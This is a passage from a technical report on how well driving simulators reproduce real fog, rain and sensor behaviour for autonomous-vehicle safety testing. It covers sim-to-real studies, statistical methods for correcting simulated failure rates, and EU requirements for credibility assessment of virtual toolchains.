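For each study, the reviewers recorded which parts of the test were real and which were simulated, including the road, traffic, sensors, vehicle motion and control computer. They recorded this separately for the researchers' method and for what it was compared with, because a simulator built from real recordings can still give wrong results. To check it, researchers need real measurements that they did not use to build it.

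About 76 per cent of the studies tried to reduce the gap between simulation and reality, and the rest only measured it. More than 94 per cent reported some kind of validation or measurement, but that figure includes studies that asked people how realistic the images looked. Only 132 studies, or 56 per cent, directly compared simulation with reality.

The reviewers also sorted the studies by what they measured:

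| What the study compared | Studies |
|---|---|
| Sensor data or perception results | 107 |
| Behaviour of the driving system, such as its speed or path | 96 |
| Motion of the vehicle, such as its acceleration | 37 |
| Safety outcomes, such as collisions | 34 |

Only 61 studies used measures from more than one of these groups, and three used all four. Only eight reported how often a system passed, failed or had to hand over control. An error in the simulated weather matters for safety if it changes what the system perceives, then how the car drives, and then whether it passes the test. A study that measures only perception cannot show whether the error would change the test result. Even the 61 studies may not have traced errors that far, and Lambertenghi and colleagues say they cannot tell from their data how many did.

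The review has no separate category for weather, so studies of rain and fog are spread among those on cameras, lidar and radar. Only three of the 235 studies used equipment that makes artificial rain, fog or spray, including the spray study by Vargas Rivero and colleagues and one on Cerema's chamber. Some other studies covered weather in different ways, such as by measuring how natural precipitation affected a lidar on a test track. The review leaves out industry reports, so companies may have done more than it shows. But outsiders can rarely check even the published work, because 80 per cent of the studies came without code, data or other material.

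### A ladder of evidence

Researchers who report that a simulation "matches" reality can mean very different things. Five kinds of match form a ladder, from the weakest evidence about safety to the strongest:

1. Similar data: the simulated images or lidar points resemble real ones.
2. Similar scores: a detector finds about the same share of objects in both.
3. The same ranking: the detector that does better in simulation also does better in reality.
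4. The same failures: the system misses the same pedestrian in the same scene.
5. The same verdict: the complete test ends in a pass in both, or a failure in both.

A simulation can match reality at one level but not at the next. For example, simulated data can look realistic but produce different scores from real data, because a detector may react to details that people overlook, such as the unnaturally sharp edges of FogDrive's haze.

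A simulation can rank detectors incorrectly even when its scores are close to the real ones. Suppose detector A scores 60 in real fog and 57 in simulated fog, while detector B scores 55 and 59. Each simulated score is within 4 points of the real one, but a developer who relied on the simulation would choose the worse detector.

Even if a simulation reproduces the real scores and ranking exactly, the failures may be in different scenes. A detector might find 90 of 100 pedestrians in both real and simulated fog, but miss ten in dark clothes in reality and the ten farthest away in simulation. The simulation would then show it detecting all ten pedestrians that it misses in reality. Hahner's fog program could cause this kind of error because it keeps or removes each lidar point based only on distance.

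The same perception failure can also produce different test results in simulation and on the track. Suppose a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour first detects a pedestrian 21.5 metres away in both. In simulation, the car starts to brake after half a second, stops in about 20.7 metres and passes the test. If the real car's computer takes a tenth of a second longer, the car needs 22.1 metres and hits the pedestrian.

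How much evidence a developer needs depends on the decision. A developer choosing between two versions of the software needs the simulation to rank them correctly, but can tolerate errors that shift both versions' scores by the same amount. Using a pass in simulation as evidence of safety requires the software to get the same pass or fail result in simulation as in reality.

### The same race in real and simulated lidar data

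*Quantifying the LiDAR Sim-to-Real Domain Shift* (Huch, Scalerandi and colleagues, 2023) is one of the best-controlled comparisons of real and simulated lidar data. It used recordings from driverless race cars in Las Vegas, which reached speeds of up to 70 metres a second. The researchers replayed the cars' recorded positions in a simulator with a virtual copy of the track. The resulting dataset has 32,951 real scans and the same number of simulated ones, with the cars in matching places.

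Earlier researchers had usually compared simulated scenes with different real ones. In one study that Huch and colleagues cite, detectors trained in CARLA scored up to 87 out of 100 in simulation, but no more than 19 on real recordings from KITTI. The roads and traffic also differed, so nobody could tell how much of the drop came from the simulated sensor.

Huch and colleagues trained a detector on each kind of scan and tested it on both. The table shows its average precision, from 0 to 100:

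| Training data | Tested on real scans | Tested on simulated scans |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 52.0 | 62.5 |
| Simulated | 38.2 | 96.8 |

Training on simulated scans instead of real ones lowered the detector's real-world performance by almost 14 points. For safety tests, the top row matters more, because a developer normally trains a system on real data and then tests it in simulation. This detector scored more than 10 points higher in simulation than in reality even without rain, fog or snow, so a perfect fog model would not remove that error.

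Some of the 10 points may come from inaccurate labels. The cars' satellite positions were not synchronised with the lidar, so some labelled boxes around real cars were in the wrong place. A detection counted as correct only if it overlapped the labelled box by at least 70 per cent. The cars are 1.9 metres wide, so a sideways error of about 34 centimetres in the label would make a perfect detection count as a miss.

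The researchers then changed the simulated scans in two ways. Training on scans with random distance errors of about 2 centimetres raised the score on real scans from 38.2 to 41.6. Deleting a fifth of the points to imitate lost echoes slightly lowered it. Yet the scans with deleted points were the closest to reality by Chamfer distance, a common measure of the difference between two sets of points, so choosing scans by that measure alone would have meant choosing the least useful training data.

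Huch and colleagues used only the positions of the points because they had not validated the simulator's intensity values. Validating them would matter for simulating bad weather, because Hahner's programs start from each point's intensity. Any errors in the clear-weather intensities would carry over into the simulated weather.

### S2R-Bench: real and simulated fog without matching scenes

*S2R-Bench* (2025) includes weather, but its simulated and real scenes do not match. The researchers drove about 700 kilometres in and around Beijing in the winter of 2023–24 with a camera, a lidar and two 4D radars. They recorded clear weather, snow and fog, then used existing programs to add snow and fog to the clear-weather recordings. The dataset has 10,117 labelled frames.

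They trained detectors in clear weather and tested them in real and simulated fog. These are the average precision scores for cars:

| Sensor | Real fog | Simulated fog |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar | 37.6 | 24.4 |
| Arbe radar | 9.0 | 28.6 |
| Oculii radar | 2.7 | 13.5 |
| Camera | 7.9 | 22.7 to 38.8 |

Simulated fog impaired lidar more than real fog did, and the other sensors less. The highest camera score, 38.8, comes from a program whose images scored the same under every disturbance, so the program probably added no fog to them. In real fog, lidar scored about four times as high as the better radar, but in simulated fog that radar scored higher. When the researchers instead trained the detectors on real bad-weather recordings, lidar came first in real fog and, by one point, in the simulated fog from two of the three programs. In the third program's fog, the Arbe radar still did better. Whether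 a simulation ranks the sensors correctly can therefore depend on the program and on how the developer trained the detectors.

But the fog probably does not explain all these differences. Fog hardly weakens radar signals, so it cannot easily account for a score as low as 9. The real fog recordings come from different drives, in which the cars may have been farther away or harder to detect for other reasons.

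The snow results support this explanation. The lidar detector scored exactly 33.20 under several simulated disturbances from two programs, including snow and bright light. The programs probably left the lidar data unchanged, which would make 33.20 the clear-weather score. In real snow, the same detector scored 54 and 58. Such a large increase probably means that the snowy scenes were easier, although snow on parked cars might also make them a little easier to detect, as Yang and Bos suggest.

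S2R-Bench calls a simulation good if its score is within 30 per cent of the real one. By this standard, one program simulated light snow well for the Arbe radar, with a score of 28.89 compared with 32.57 in reality. However, 28.89 is another score that recurs under unrelated disturbances, so the program may have met the standard without adding any snow to the radar data.

One perfect match between simulated and real fog is probably a copying error. After training on simulated data, the lidar detector and both radar detectors have exactly the same reported scores in real fog as in simulated fog, but the same figures also appear in the results for detectors trained in clear weather.

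Paired datasets such as TWICE avoid unmatched scenes. S2R-Bench is larger and includes natural fog and snow, but it cannot separate the effect of weather from that of the scene.

### Simulated radar

In *A Multi-Layered Approach for Measuring the Simulation-to-Reality Gap of Radar Perception* (2021), Ngo, Bauer and Resch recreated real test drives from two sites in simulation and ran three radar models on the same scenes: an ideal radar, a model trained on real measurements, and a model that traced radio waves through a virtual copy of the test site. Because the traffic was the same for all three, differences between their results came from the models themselves.

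Later work has focused on training. In *RadSimReal*, Bialer and Haitman (2024) simulate a radar without knowing how its manufacturer designed it. They measure how the radar displays a single small reflector, which appears as a blurred spot because radar measures direction coarsely. For a virtual street, they calculate the position and strength of every reflection, replace each with the measured spot, add the spots together and add noise.

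Three detectors trained on 10,000 synthetic radar images were tested on three sets of real ones. On one set, a detector scored 57.6 after training on synthetic images and 55.5 after training on real images from the same collection. On the other two sets, its scores after the two kinds of training differed by about one point or less.

This is strong evidence that the images are useful for training, but Bialer and Haitman did not test whether a detector scores the same on real and synthetic images. Huch's results show that the two questions can have different answers, since training in simulation lowered scores in reality while testing in simulation raised scores. Bialer and Haitman also do not describe adding rain or snow, although one of their real test sets includes snow.

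Their synthetic images were also statistically very close to real ones. On a common measure of the difference between image collections, where lower means more similar, the real training images scored 6.54 against the synthetic images and 6.76 against other real images. But the measure uses a network trained on ordinary photographs, so it may not capture features that matter in radar images.

*RadarTwin* (2026), a newer simulator for indoor radar, separately tests whether its simulated signals resemble real ones and whether a model trained on them works on real measurements. For the first test, researchers moved household objects in front of the radar on a turntable and a rail. The simulation reproduced the objects' distances and the order of the materials by brightness. However, the real recordings had more background clutter, and a bottle filled with liquid appeared brighter in them than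 in the simulation. On a road, wet surfaces could cause similar errors if the simulation leaves out the water.

### Whether failures carry over

To find out whether a simulated failure also happens in reality, researchers have to run the same driving software in simulation and on a physical vehicle. Small cars make this cheaper and safer. Stocco and colleagues used the Donkey Car for *Mind the Gap!* (2021). It is a 1:16-scale vehicle that learns to stay in its lane and comes with a simulator that models it in detail. The 2026 review, which Stocco co-wrote, cites this study and another as evidence that failures found in simulation may carry over only partly to the physical vehicle.

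Scale-model cars are less useful for testing weather because fog does not scale down with them. In fog with a visibility of 50 metres, a full-size car receives less than 6 per cent of the contrast of an object 48 metres away. A 1:16-scale car receives 84 per cent at the equivalent distance of 3 metres. Engineers could thicken the fog, but the false echoes and the size of the droplets relative to the scene would also change.

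Some researchers have used full-size cars. According to Lambertenghi and colleagues, Fremont and colleagues specified scenarios in simulation and then ran matching ones with a real vehicle. The review calls for new collections of such pairs that report every combination of pass and fail. An invented example with 100 fog tests shows why:

| | Passes on the track | Fails on the track |
|---|---|---|
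| Passes in simulation | 82 | 6 |
| Fails in simulation | 8 | 4 |

The system fails 12 of the 100 tests in simulation and 10 on the track, so the failure rates look similar. The verdicts agree in 86 tests. But the simulation misses 6 of the 10 real failures, which gives the developer false confidence, and 8 of its 12 failures are false alarms. A simulator that passed every test would agree with the track in 90 tests while detecting no failures.

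Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the two kinds of disagreement separately, and separating routine tests from those close to the limit, where a small error can change the verdict. If most of the 100 tests took place in light fog with a pedestrian in bright clothes, high agreement would be easy to achieve. Paired results can also help engineers correct a simulated failure rate, if the pairs represent the tests used to calculate that rate.

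### When two simulators disagree

Developers sometimes check a test result by repeating the test in a second simulator. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite three studies as evidence that simulators can give different results for the same driver-assistance system, and that these results can also differ from reality. They do not report how often this happens.

Some differences between simulators' results are due to chance. Repeated runs in one simulator can end differently, for example because its programs exchange data at slightly different times. Suppose a self-driving system passes a difficult test in 80 per cent of runs in each of two simulators. If engineers run the test once in each, the results will differ 32 per cent of the time. They need to repeat the test before concluding that the simulators differ.

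If the simulators still disagree, at least one is wrong about that test, so the test is a good candidate for the track. Researchers have built methods around this idea. MultiSim searches for failures across several simulators, while digital siblings combines the simulators' predictions and compares the result with a digital twin of a small physical car. Lambertenghi and colleagues caution that these methods' reported benefits do not show that simulators that agree with each other also agree with reality.

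Agreement between two simulators is most convincing when they have different weaknesses. Suppose each wrongly passes 10 per cent of the tests that the real car would fail. Both will wrongly pass only 1 per cent of those tests if their errors are independent, but could wrongly pass the full 10 per cent if the errors have the same cause. FogDrive and SCOPE, for instance, use the same formula for camera fog, so a match between their results would not show whether that formula is accurate.

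### Whether a harsher simulation is enough

A simulation does not have to match reality to test a single camera that only loses contrast as fog thickens, as long as the simulation is harsher. If the camera can detect a pedestrian in simulated fog that is thicker than real fog, it should also cope with the thinner fog on the road. This reasoning can fail for a complete vehicle, because the vehicle changes its behaviour when its sensors get worse.

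Suppose a car slows from 80 to 30 kilometres an hour when its software decides that visibility is below 60 metres. It detects pedestrians at half the visibility, starts to brake half a second later and decelerates at 7 metres per second squared. The developer tests it in simulated fog that is thicker than the fog on the road:

| | Simulated fog | Real fog |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | 50 m | 80 m |
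| Speed | 30 km/h | 80 km/h |
| Distance at which the car detects the pedestrian | 25 m | 40 m |
| Distance it needs to stop | 9 m | 46 m |
| Verdict | Pass | Collision |

Only the thicker fog triggers the safety function, so the most dangerous fog may be just too thin to trigger it. In the Tesla crashes that NHTSA is investigating, the software allegedly failed to detect poor visibility in time.

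Combining sensors causes a similar problem. In light fog, a lidar may return a few false points that the software treats as real. If the simulated fog is much harsher, the lidar data may become so poor that the software ignores them and relies on radar, which still works. The car would pass the harsher test but could fail in the milder fog. False points can also make a car brake for no reason, so it is already moving slowly when the pedestrian appears. The car would then pass a test that checks only for collisions.

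A simulation can also be too harsh for one sensor and too mild for another. In S2R-Bench, simulated fog lowered the lidar score too much, but a detector that combined the camera with the Arbe radar scored 25.1 in simulated fog and only 14.0 in real fog. Differences between the simulated and real scenes may explain some of this. Still, a developer who knew only the lidar result might wrongly assume that the simulation was also too harsh for a system using camera and radar.

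A more severe weather setting does not always worsen the data from even a single sensor. Xia and colleagues cite lidar tests in Cerema's chamber that showed this for rain.

Developers can compensate for an imperfect simulation by setting a stricter pass mark, such as requiring the car to stop at least 5 metres before the pedestrian. Lambertenghi and colleagues consider stricter criteria reasonable when false confidence would be more harmful than a false alarm, but they want developers to report how many extra false alarms result. The margin helps only if it is larger than the simulation's error. In the example above, the car stops 16 metres short of the pedestrian in simulated fog, so it would pass the stricter test and still crash in real fog.

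Testing at many fog densities would reveal the problem in this example, because the car would also fail in simulated fog with a visibility of 80 metres. But if the simulated radar is too reliable at every density, engineers can find the error only by comparing the radar with real measurements.

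## What a large set of synthetic tests can prove about failure rates

Developers would like to use simulated tests to show how rarely a system fails, because real tests in fog are scarce and simulated ones are cheap. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the US research institute RAND, shows that road testing alone is too slow. In 2013, US crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 per cent confidence that automated vehicles do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take a hundred cars, driving day and night at 25 mph, about 12.5 years.

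The figure of 275 million miles is the best case. If the cars were as dangerous as human drivers, measuring their death rate to within 20 per cent would require the fleet to drive until about 96 people had died, which would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years. Waymo's nearly 200 million driverless miles fall short of even 275 million, and few of them were in fog. If one mile in 1,000 is foggy, a fleet would need 275 billion miles of ordinary driving to collect 275 million in fog.

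### A few real tests without a failure

Developers can make the problem smaller by counting encounters instead of miles. Suppose a developer wants to know how often its perception system misses a pedestrian in fog, meaning that it fails to detect the pedestrian in time for the car to stop. This example and its results are invented.

If the true miss rate is p, the chance of n independent runs without a miss is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for p gives the highest miss rate that n flawless runs cannot rule out at 95 per cent confidence:

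p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For more than about 30 runs, this is close to 3/n. Kalra and Paddock used the same formula, with miles in place of runs.

| Independent runs without a miss | Upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 36 | 8% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

TWICE has 36 runs in rain, including six track runs of the Euro NCAP cyclist test. A system that passed all six could still miss more than a third of cyclists. If the system misses once, the developer needs more runs, 473 in total, to get the bound on the miss rate down to 1 per cent.

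Images from the same run are correlated, so they count as fewer independent tests than their number suggests. A 25-second run at 30 images a second gives 750 images of the same pedestrian, in the same clothes and the same fog. If the system misses the pedestrian in one image, it will probably miss them in the next. When any two of m images have a correlation of r, the set is equivalent to about m/(1 + (m − 1)r) independent images. With an r of 0.5, the 750 images are equivalent to about two. An engineer who counted six flawless runs as 4,500 independent tests would report an upper bound on the failure rate of 0.07 per cent, instead of the 39 per cent obtained by counting each run as one test.

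Synthetic data can mislead in the same way. For example, FogDrive's 132,996 frames come from only 666 scenes. The runs also have to vary as much as real encounters do, because repeating a test 299 times with the same dummy in the same fog reveals little about other pedestrians in different fog conditions.

### Correcting a synthetic miss rate

Suppose a developer runs 100,000 varied synthetic scenes of a pedestrian in fog, and the system misses the pedestrian in 800 of them, or 0.8 per cent. With that many scenes, chance could shift this rate by just 0.06 percentage points or so either way. That margin applies only to the failure rate in the simulator. If the simulated fog is easier for the system than real fog, the test will underestimate the real failure rate, and running a million scenes would narrow the margin without correcting the underestimate.

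To measure the simulator's error, the developer runs 200 tests on a track and repeats each one in a digital twin that uses the same simulator:

| | Detected on the track | Missed on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Detected in the twin | 193 | 4 |
| Missed in the twin | 1 | 2 |

The system misses six pedestrians on the track and three in the twin, with two tests producing a miss in both. The twin's miss rate is therefore too low by (6 − 3)/200, or 1.5 percentage points. Adding this to the synthetic result gives a corrected miss rate of 0.8 + 1.5 = 2.3 per cent.

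The margin of error comes almost entirely from the 200 pairs. Each pair scores 1 if the system missed the pedestrian only on the track, −1 if it missed them only in the twin, and 0 otherwise. The scores have a variance of about 0.025, so the standard error of their average is √(0.025/200), or 1.1 percentage points. The 95 per cent margin is about twice that, so the corrected rate is 2.3 per cent, plus or minus about 2.2 points. Running a million more synthetic scenes would narrow the margin by less than a thousandth of a point.

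The 200 track tests alone would have given a miss rate of 3.0 per cent, give or take 2.4 points. The 100,000 synthetic scenes therefore improved precision only as much as about 35 more track tests would have. To cut the margin to half a point at the same level of agreement, the developer would need about 3,850 pairs.

Even these margins are rough, because they assume that the errors follow a bell curve, but the correction depends on only five tests in which the track and the twin disagreed. If each disagreement were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as four to one would occur 37.5 per cent of the time, so the developer can't be sure that the twin is too lenient. For the track tests alone, the bell curve gives a range of 0.6 to 5.4 per cent, while an exact calculation gives 1.1 to 6.4 per cent.

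Even if the track and the twin agreed in all 200 tests, the twin could still overlook real misses in up to 1.5 per cent of encounters, according to the zero-failure formula. That is almost twice the miss rate in the synthetic scenes.

Many studies have too few real tests to correct a simulated miss rate. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) covers 10,782 simulated scenarios and a limited set of experiments with a physical vehicle. Perception also got worse in the physical experiments, as the simulation had predicted. This supports the direction of the effect but does not show how far to adjust the miss rate.

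### Prediction-powered inference and control variates

The correction above is a simple case of prediction-powered inference, which combines a small set of measurements with many machine-learning predictions (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, *Prediction-Powered Inference*, 2023). The method makes no assumptions about the algorithm that produces the predictions, so a poor simulator makes the corrected rate less precise but does not bias it, as long as the pairs are representative.

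An older method, control variates, gives the simulated results less weight when they predict the real ones poorly. The estimate is

real rate in the pairs − w × (twin's rate in the pairs − rate in the synthetic scenes)

With w = 1, this is the same correction as before: 3.0 − (1.5 − 0.8) = 2.3. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, give the best weight as

w = k/(k + n) · Cov(F, G)/Var(G)

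where n is the number of pairs, k the number of extra synthetic scenes, F the real result and G the twin's result. In the invented example w is about 0.65, which gives a miss rate of 2.5 per cent, give or take 2.1 points.

The benefit of the synthetic scenes depends on the correlation ρ between the paired results. With unlimited synthetic scenes, the variance falls to 1 − ρ² times the variance from real tests alone. Halving the margin of error requires a correlation of 0.87, but the correlation in the example is only 0.46.

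Luo and colleagues, most of them at the chipmaker NVIDIA, reconstructed recorded drives in a simulator and compared how close the real and simulated cars came to another vehicle at intersections. The correlation was much higher, at 0.995, probably in part because the simulator started from recordings of the same scenes. With 138 pairs of real and simulated drives and 781 further simulated scenes, they matched the precision of 807 real drives.

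Luo and colleagues estimated an average distance, not the frequency of a rare failure. Two simulations can produce nearly the same average distance but differ in the few cases that end in a collision. They say their method does not cover such extremes, and that developers also need to target known failures. Their scenes were intersections and curved roads, so the result does not show that a simulator would do as well in fog.

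Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, tested prediction-powered inference on a robot arm that picks up objects. When the correlation between simulated and real results was 0.72, simulation reduced the number of real trials needed by more than a quarter. It gave no reduction in another experiment, where the correlation was about zero. The benefit levelled off after about 5,000 simulated trials, even when they ran 50,000.

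They warn that control variates can produce margins that are too narrow when there are few pairs, because the method estimates the variance from those same pairs. Their own method avoids this by using margins that are valid for any number of trials. A developer with only six real misses should prefer such margins, even if they are wider.

### Weighting weather by exposure

The 200 pairs have to represent the 100,000 scenes, and those scenes have to represent the fog that the car will meet. In the invented example, the system missed the pedestrian in 3 of the 200 paired twin tests (1.5 per cent), but in 0.8 per cent of the larger set. At a rate of 0.8 per cent, three or more misses in 200 tests would occur about one time in five, so the difference may be due to chance. But the track tests may have been harder than the average synthetic scene, in which case the correction of 1.5 points would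 not apply to the whole set.

Developers can reduce this problem by dividing the weather into bands and weighting each by its exposure, the share of real encounters that take place in it. Suppose the 0.8 per cent comes from these three bands:

| Visibility | Share of encounters in fog | Synthetic miss rate | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 100 m | 90% | 0.2% | 0.18 points |
| 50 to 100 m | 8% | 4% | 0.32 points |
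| Under 50 m | 2% | 15% | 0.30 points |

The densest fog makes up 2 per cent of encounters but causes more than a third of the misses. If the developer had run the same number of scenes in each band and taken a plain average, the calculated miss rate would have been 6.4 per cent, eight times too high. A dataset like FogDrive, with equal numbers of scenes at each fog density, is useful for comparing densities, but its average score is not a failure rate.

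The correction must use the same weights. If all 200 pairs came from fog with a visibility under 50 metres, which makes up 2 per cent of encounters, an error of 1.5 points there would add only 0.03 points to the overall miss rate. The developer would know nothing about the simulator's error in the other 98 per cent.

The exposure figures are uncertain because weather stations record how often fog occurs, not how often a car meets a pedestrian in it. If 4 per cent of encounters took place in the densest fog instead of 2 per cent, with correspondingly fewer in the lightest, the overall miss rate would rise from 0.8 to 1.1 per cent. This 0.3-point difference is about five times the margin of error from running only 100,000 scenes.

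### Testing rare cases more often

Most random tests cover easy cases. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* gives the example of one car following another. At most speeds and distances, the cars don't collide when the leading car brakes hard, and only tests near the limit of safe driving end in a collision.

Importance sampling makes estimates of rare failures more precise by running dangerous cases more often than they occur in reality, then reducing their weight in the result. Suppose the system fails only when dense fog, dark clothing and a bend coincide. This happens in one encounter in 1,000, and the system then misses one pedestrian in five, so the overall miss rate is 0.02 per cent. A test of 100,000 ordinary scenes would produce only about 20 misses, and chance could easily put the estimate off by 40 per cent. If engineers use the dangerous combination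 in half of the scenes instead, they get about 10,000 misses. The combination is now 500 times as common as in reality, so each miss counts as 1/500 of a miss. The estimate is still 0.02 per cent, but the margin of error shrinks to about 2 per cent of that value.

The savings in published tests vary widely:

- O'Kelly (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-Event Simulation*, estimated the probability of a motorway accident 2 to 20 times faster than with ordinary random sampling.
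- *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019) estimated that openpilot, driver-assistance software from the company Comma AI, failed once every 1,250 simulated miles. It needed about a hundredth as many simulations as standard methods.
- *Adaptive Testing for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) cut the number of simulated overtaking tests from about 55,000 to 385 by choosing riskier traffic. Adding control variates cut it to 12.

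These methods save computing time but don't correct the simulator's errors. Twelve well-chosen tests can produce the same accident-rate estimate as 55,000 ordinary ones, including any error in it. The methods also depend on knowing which conditions cause failures. If engineers concentrate on dense fog but the system fails in light fog with low sun, they may sample that case too rarely to notice.

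A search for failures doesn't need to weight scenarios by how often they occur on the road, but without those weights it can't give a failure rate. Kodiak, a developer of self-driving lorries, uses one tool to estimate how often collisions of different severities will occur and to compare the result with human drivers. It uses another to search for unusual situations that could cause a collision. If the second tool finds 50 collisions in 1,000 attempts, the collision rate on the road is not 5 per cent, because the attempts were not a representative sample of driving.

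### How much of the weather the tests cover

Before engineers can weight conditions, they have to list them. For fog, they might vary the visibility, droplet size, patchiness, daylight, clothing, distance, speed and road layout. Five values for each of these eight parameters give 390,625 combinations, nearly four times the number of scenes in the example. A few dozen well-chosen scenes can include every pair of values at least once, but they could still miss a failure that needs three particular values at once.

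ISO 34505:2025, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025), describes how to choose and evaluate scenario-based tests for systems that drive without constant human supervision. Developers rate scenarios by criteria such as frequency, criticality and complexity, then turn them into test cases with defined inputs, steps, test platforms and expected results. The standard also describes how to assess whether the tests cover the system's functional and technical requirements and its operational domain, and how to choose an efficient set of priority tests.

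The most critical conditions can be rare. In the fog example, light fog is the most frequent condition but dense fog is the most critical, so a developer who chose tests by frequency alone would run only 2 per cent of them in the densest fog.

Covering a condition also doesn't show that the system is safe in it. One successful scene in each of the 390,625 combinations would cover the whole grid, but the upper bound on the miss rate for any single combination would still be 95 per cent. Engineers can lower this bound by pooling similar combinations if they assume that the system behaves in much the same way across the pool.

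An earlier standard for motorways, ISO 34502 (ISO, 2022), recommends a representative set of scenarios for finding unknown hazards, and an annex describes random testing within set limits. Random tests can reveal unexpected combinations of the chosen parameters, but they can't add a parameter that engineers left out. The standard's scenario analysis also leaves to other standards any weaknesses specific to one system, such as a machine-learning algorithm that misclassifies an object.

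### Conditions that nobody modelled

The safety engineer Philip Koopman has long argued that these omissions may be too numerous to fix one by one. In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a 2018 talk at a NASA workshop, he pointed out that simulation tests only what engineers have thought of. He compared two imaginary cars that each meet a dangerous surprise once every million miles. The developers test both for a billion miles and fix every problem they find.

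Suppose two cars each meet a surprise once every million miles on average, and each is tested for a billion miles. The first car faces 100 kinds of surprise, each of which occurs once every 100 million miles. Its developers see each kind about ten times and, with luck, fix them all. The second car faces 100,000 kinds, each of which occurs once every 100 billion miles. Its developers see only about 1 per cent of them. After they fix those, the car still meets a surprise every 1.01 million miles, only slightly less often than before.

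This is the heavy-tail problem, in which each rare event is negligible but together they make up most of the danger. Nobody knows which of the two cars is closer to reality, and Koopman put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" on the slide. Weather makes the problem worse because it combines with everything else on the road. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman recalls an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training had included neither rain nor construction zones. Testing a grid of fog densities and droplet sizes would not have revealed this fault unless someone had also varied the colour of the clothes.

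Fixing the failures that a simulator finds can create false confidence. If the developer in the example corrects all 800 misses and runs the same scenes again, the miss rate may fall to zero. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) cite the pesticide paradox, a principle from software testing which holds that a program that passes a fixed set of tests is free only of the faults those tests can find. The developer needs new scenes to estimate the new miss rate. New paired tests are also needed, because the updated software may react differently to the simulator's errors.

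### Road monitoring, surprise rates and a narrower domain

One option is to keep looking for surprises after the cars are on the road. *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) describes a safety argument in which the developer reports unusual situations and responds to near misses before a similar event causes harm. The developer then has to show only that a serious accident is unlikely to happen before it responds.

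They add that such an argument has to account for surprises that occur together. One fog bank can expose many cars to the same unmodelled condition within minutes, before engineers can respond. A near miss may also go unrecorded if the car never detected the pedestrian. Koopman points out in the later essay that retraining does not always fix the fault.

Monitoring can also help a developer estimate how many surprises remain. A standard statistical method, the Good–Turing estimate, divides the number of kinds of event seen exactly once by the total number of observations to estimate the chance that the next event will be of a new kind. In Koopman's example, both cars meet about 1,000 surprises in a billion miles. The first car meets almost every kind several times, so hardly any new ones remain. The second meets about 990 kinds only once, so the method predicts one new kind every 1.01 million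 miles, matching Koopman's figure.

A developer could apply this to fog by recording every encounter that the simulator's parameters do not describe. If 10,000 foggy encounters include 20 kinds of surprise that each occurred once, about 0.2 per cent of future encounters will bring a new kind. The result depends on how engineers define a kind and on whether the car detects surprises. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), a post by Koopman, argues that automated vehicles will need to detect surprises to remain safe. This is difficult because machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. Robotaxi companies use remote staff to help in such situations, but the car must first detect that it needs help.

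Developers can also narrow the operational design domain. If the car in the example stops operating when visibility falls below 100 metres, this excludes a tenth of its foggy encounters and lowers its miss rate in synthetic tests from 0.8 to 0.2 per cent. Developers can then concentrate their real tests on the lighter fog that remains.

But if the car fails to detect the denser fog one time in ten and keeps driving, the miss rate rises from 0.2 to about 0.27 per cent. The developer therefore also needs paired tests of the visibility detector, especially in fog close to the limit.

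## What regulators and standards require of virtual tests

In the European Union, a maker can't sell a driverless vehicle until an approval authority has approved its type, and virtual tests can form part of the evidence. The authority therefore has to judge both the vehicle and the virtual toolchain, meaning the simulation programs and models that produced the results. Regulators use the term "credibility assessment" for a documented check that a toolchain is accurate enough for its intended use.

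### The EU rules

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) applies to fully automated vehicles that carry passengers or goods within a fixed area or along a fixed route, and to cars that park themselves. Its definition of operational safety covers the risks from missed detections, fog and rain, so a manufacturer has to address these risks if its vehicle's operational design domain includes fog.

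Part 4 of the regulation's Annex III bases credibility on five properties:

- Capability: what the toolchain can simulate, and the risks of relying on it.
- Accuracy: how closely its output matches real data.
- Correctness: whether its data and algorithms are sound.
- Usability: how much training and experience its users need.
- Fitness for purpose: whether it suits the vehicle's operational design domain and the assessment.

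A toolchain can be correct but unfit for its purpose. For example, a program may apply the camera fog formula without coding errors but be unsuitable for night tests, because the formula assumes daylight.

The maker has to store every version of the toolchain that produced evidence for approval, and be able to trace each result to the version and settings that produced it. Some models use random numbers, as Hahner's fog program does when it places false lidar points. For these models, the maker must also report how much the results vary and be able to repeat any run exactly. The same requirements would apply to generated scenes like Waymo's.

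The people who validate and use the toolchain must be competent, and the manufacturer must explain why it trusts them. Under the regulation, the authority may not substitute its judgement "with that of the manufacturer". Read literally, this forbids the authority from deferring to the manufacturer, but it was probably meant to stop the authority from overruling the manufacturer on this point.

Before comparing the toolchain with reality, the maker has to check that the programs work as designed. This includes looking for coding errors, estimating numerical errors such as rounding, and comparing the output with exact solutions where they exist. For uniform daytime fog, an engineer can check the simulated contrast against the camera fog formula. The maker also varies the inputs slightly to find which affect the results most.

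Validation compares the simulation with the real world. The regulation suggests measures such as the detection rate and the moment the car starts to brake. It also lists weather, camera, lidar and radar models among the parts that a maker may validate, either separately, together or both ways. Separate checks could miss a scene in which the camera images show thicker fog than the lidar data.

Finally, the maker estimates the uncertainty of the results and adds safety margins where necessary. It collects all this in a "simulation handbook" for the authority, which may also carry out physical tests. The outcome defines the envelope, the conditions in which the maker can use the toolchain as evidence. If the envelope covers only daytime fog with a visibility of 50 to 200 metres, a simulated pass in thicker fog or at night does not count as evidence.

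### No fixed limit on the gap

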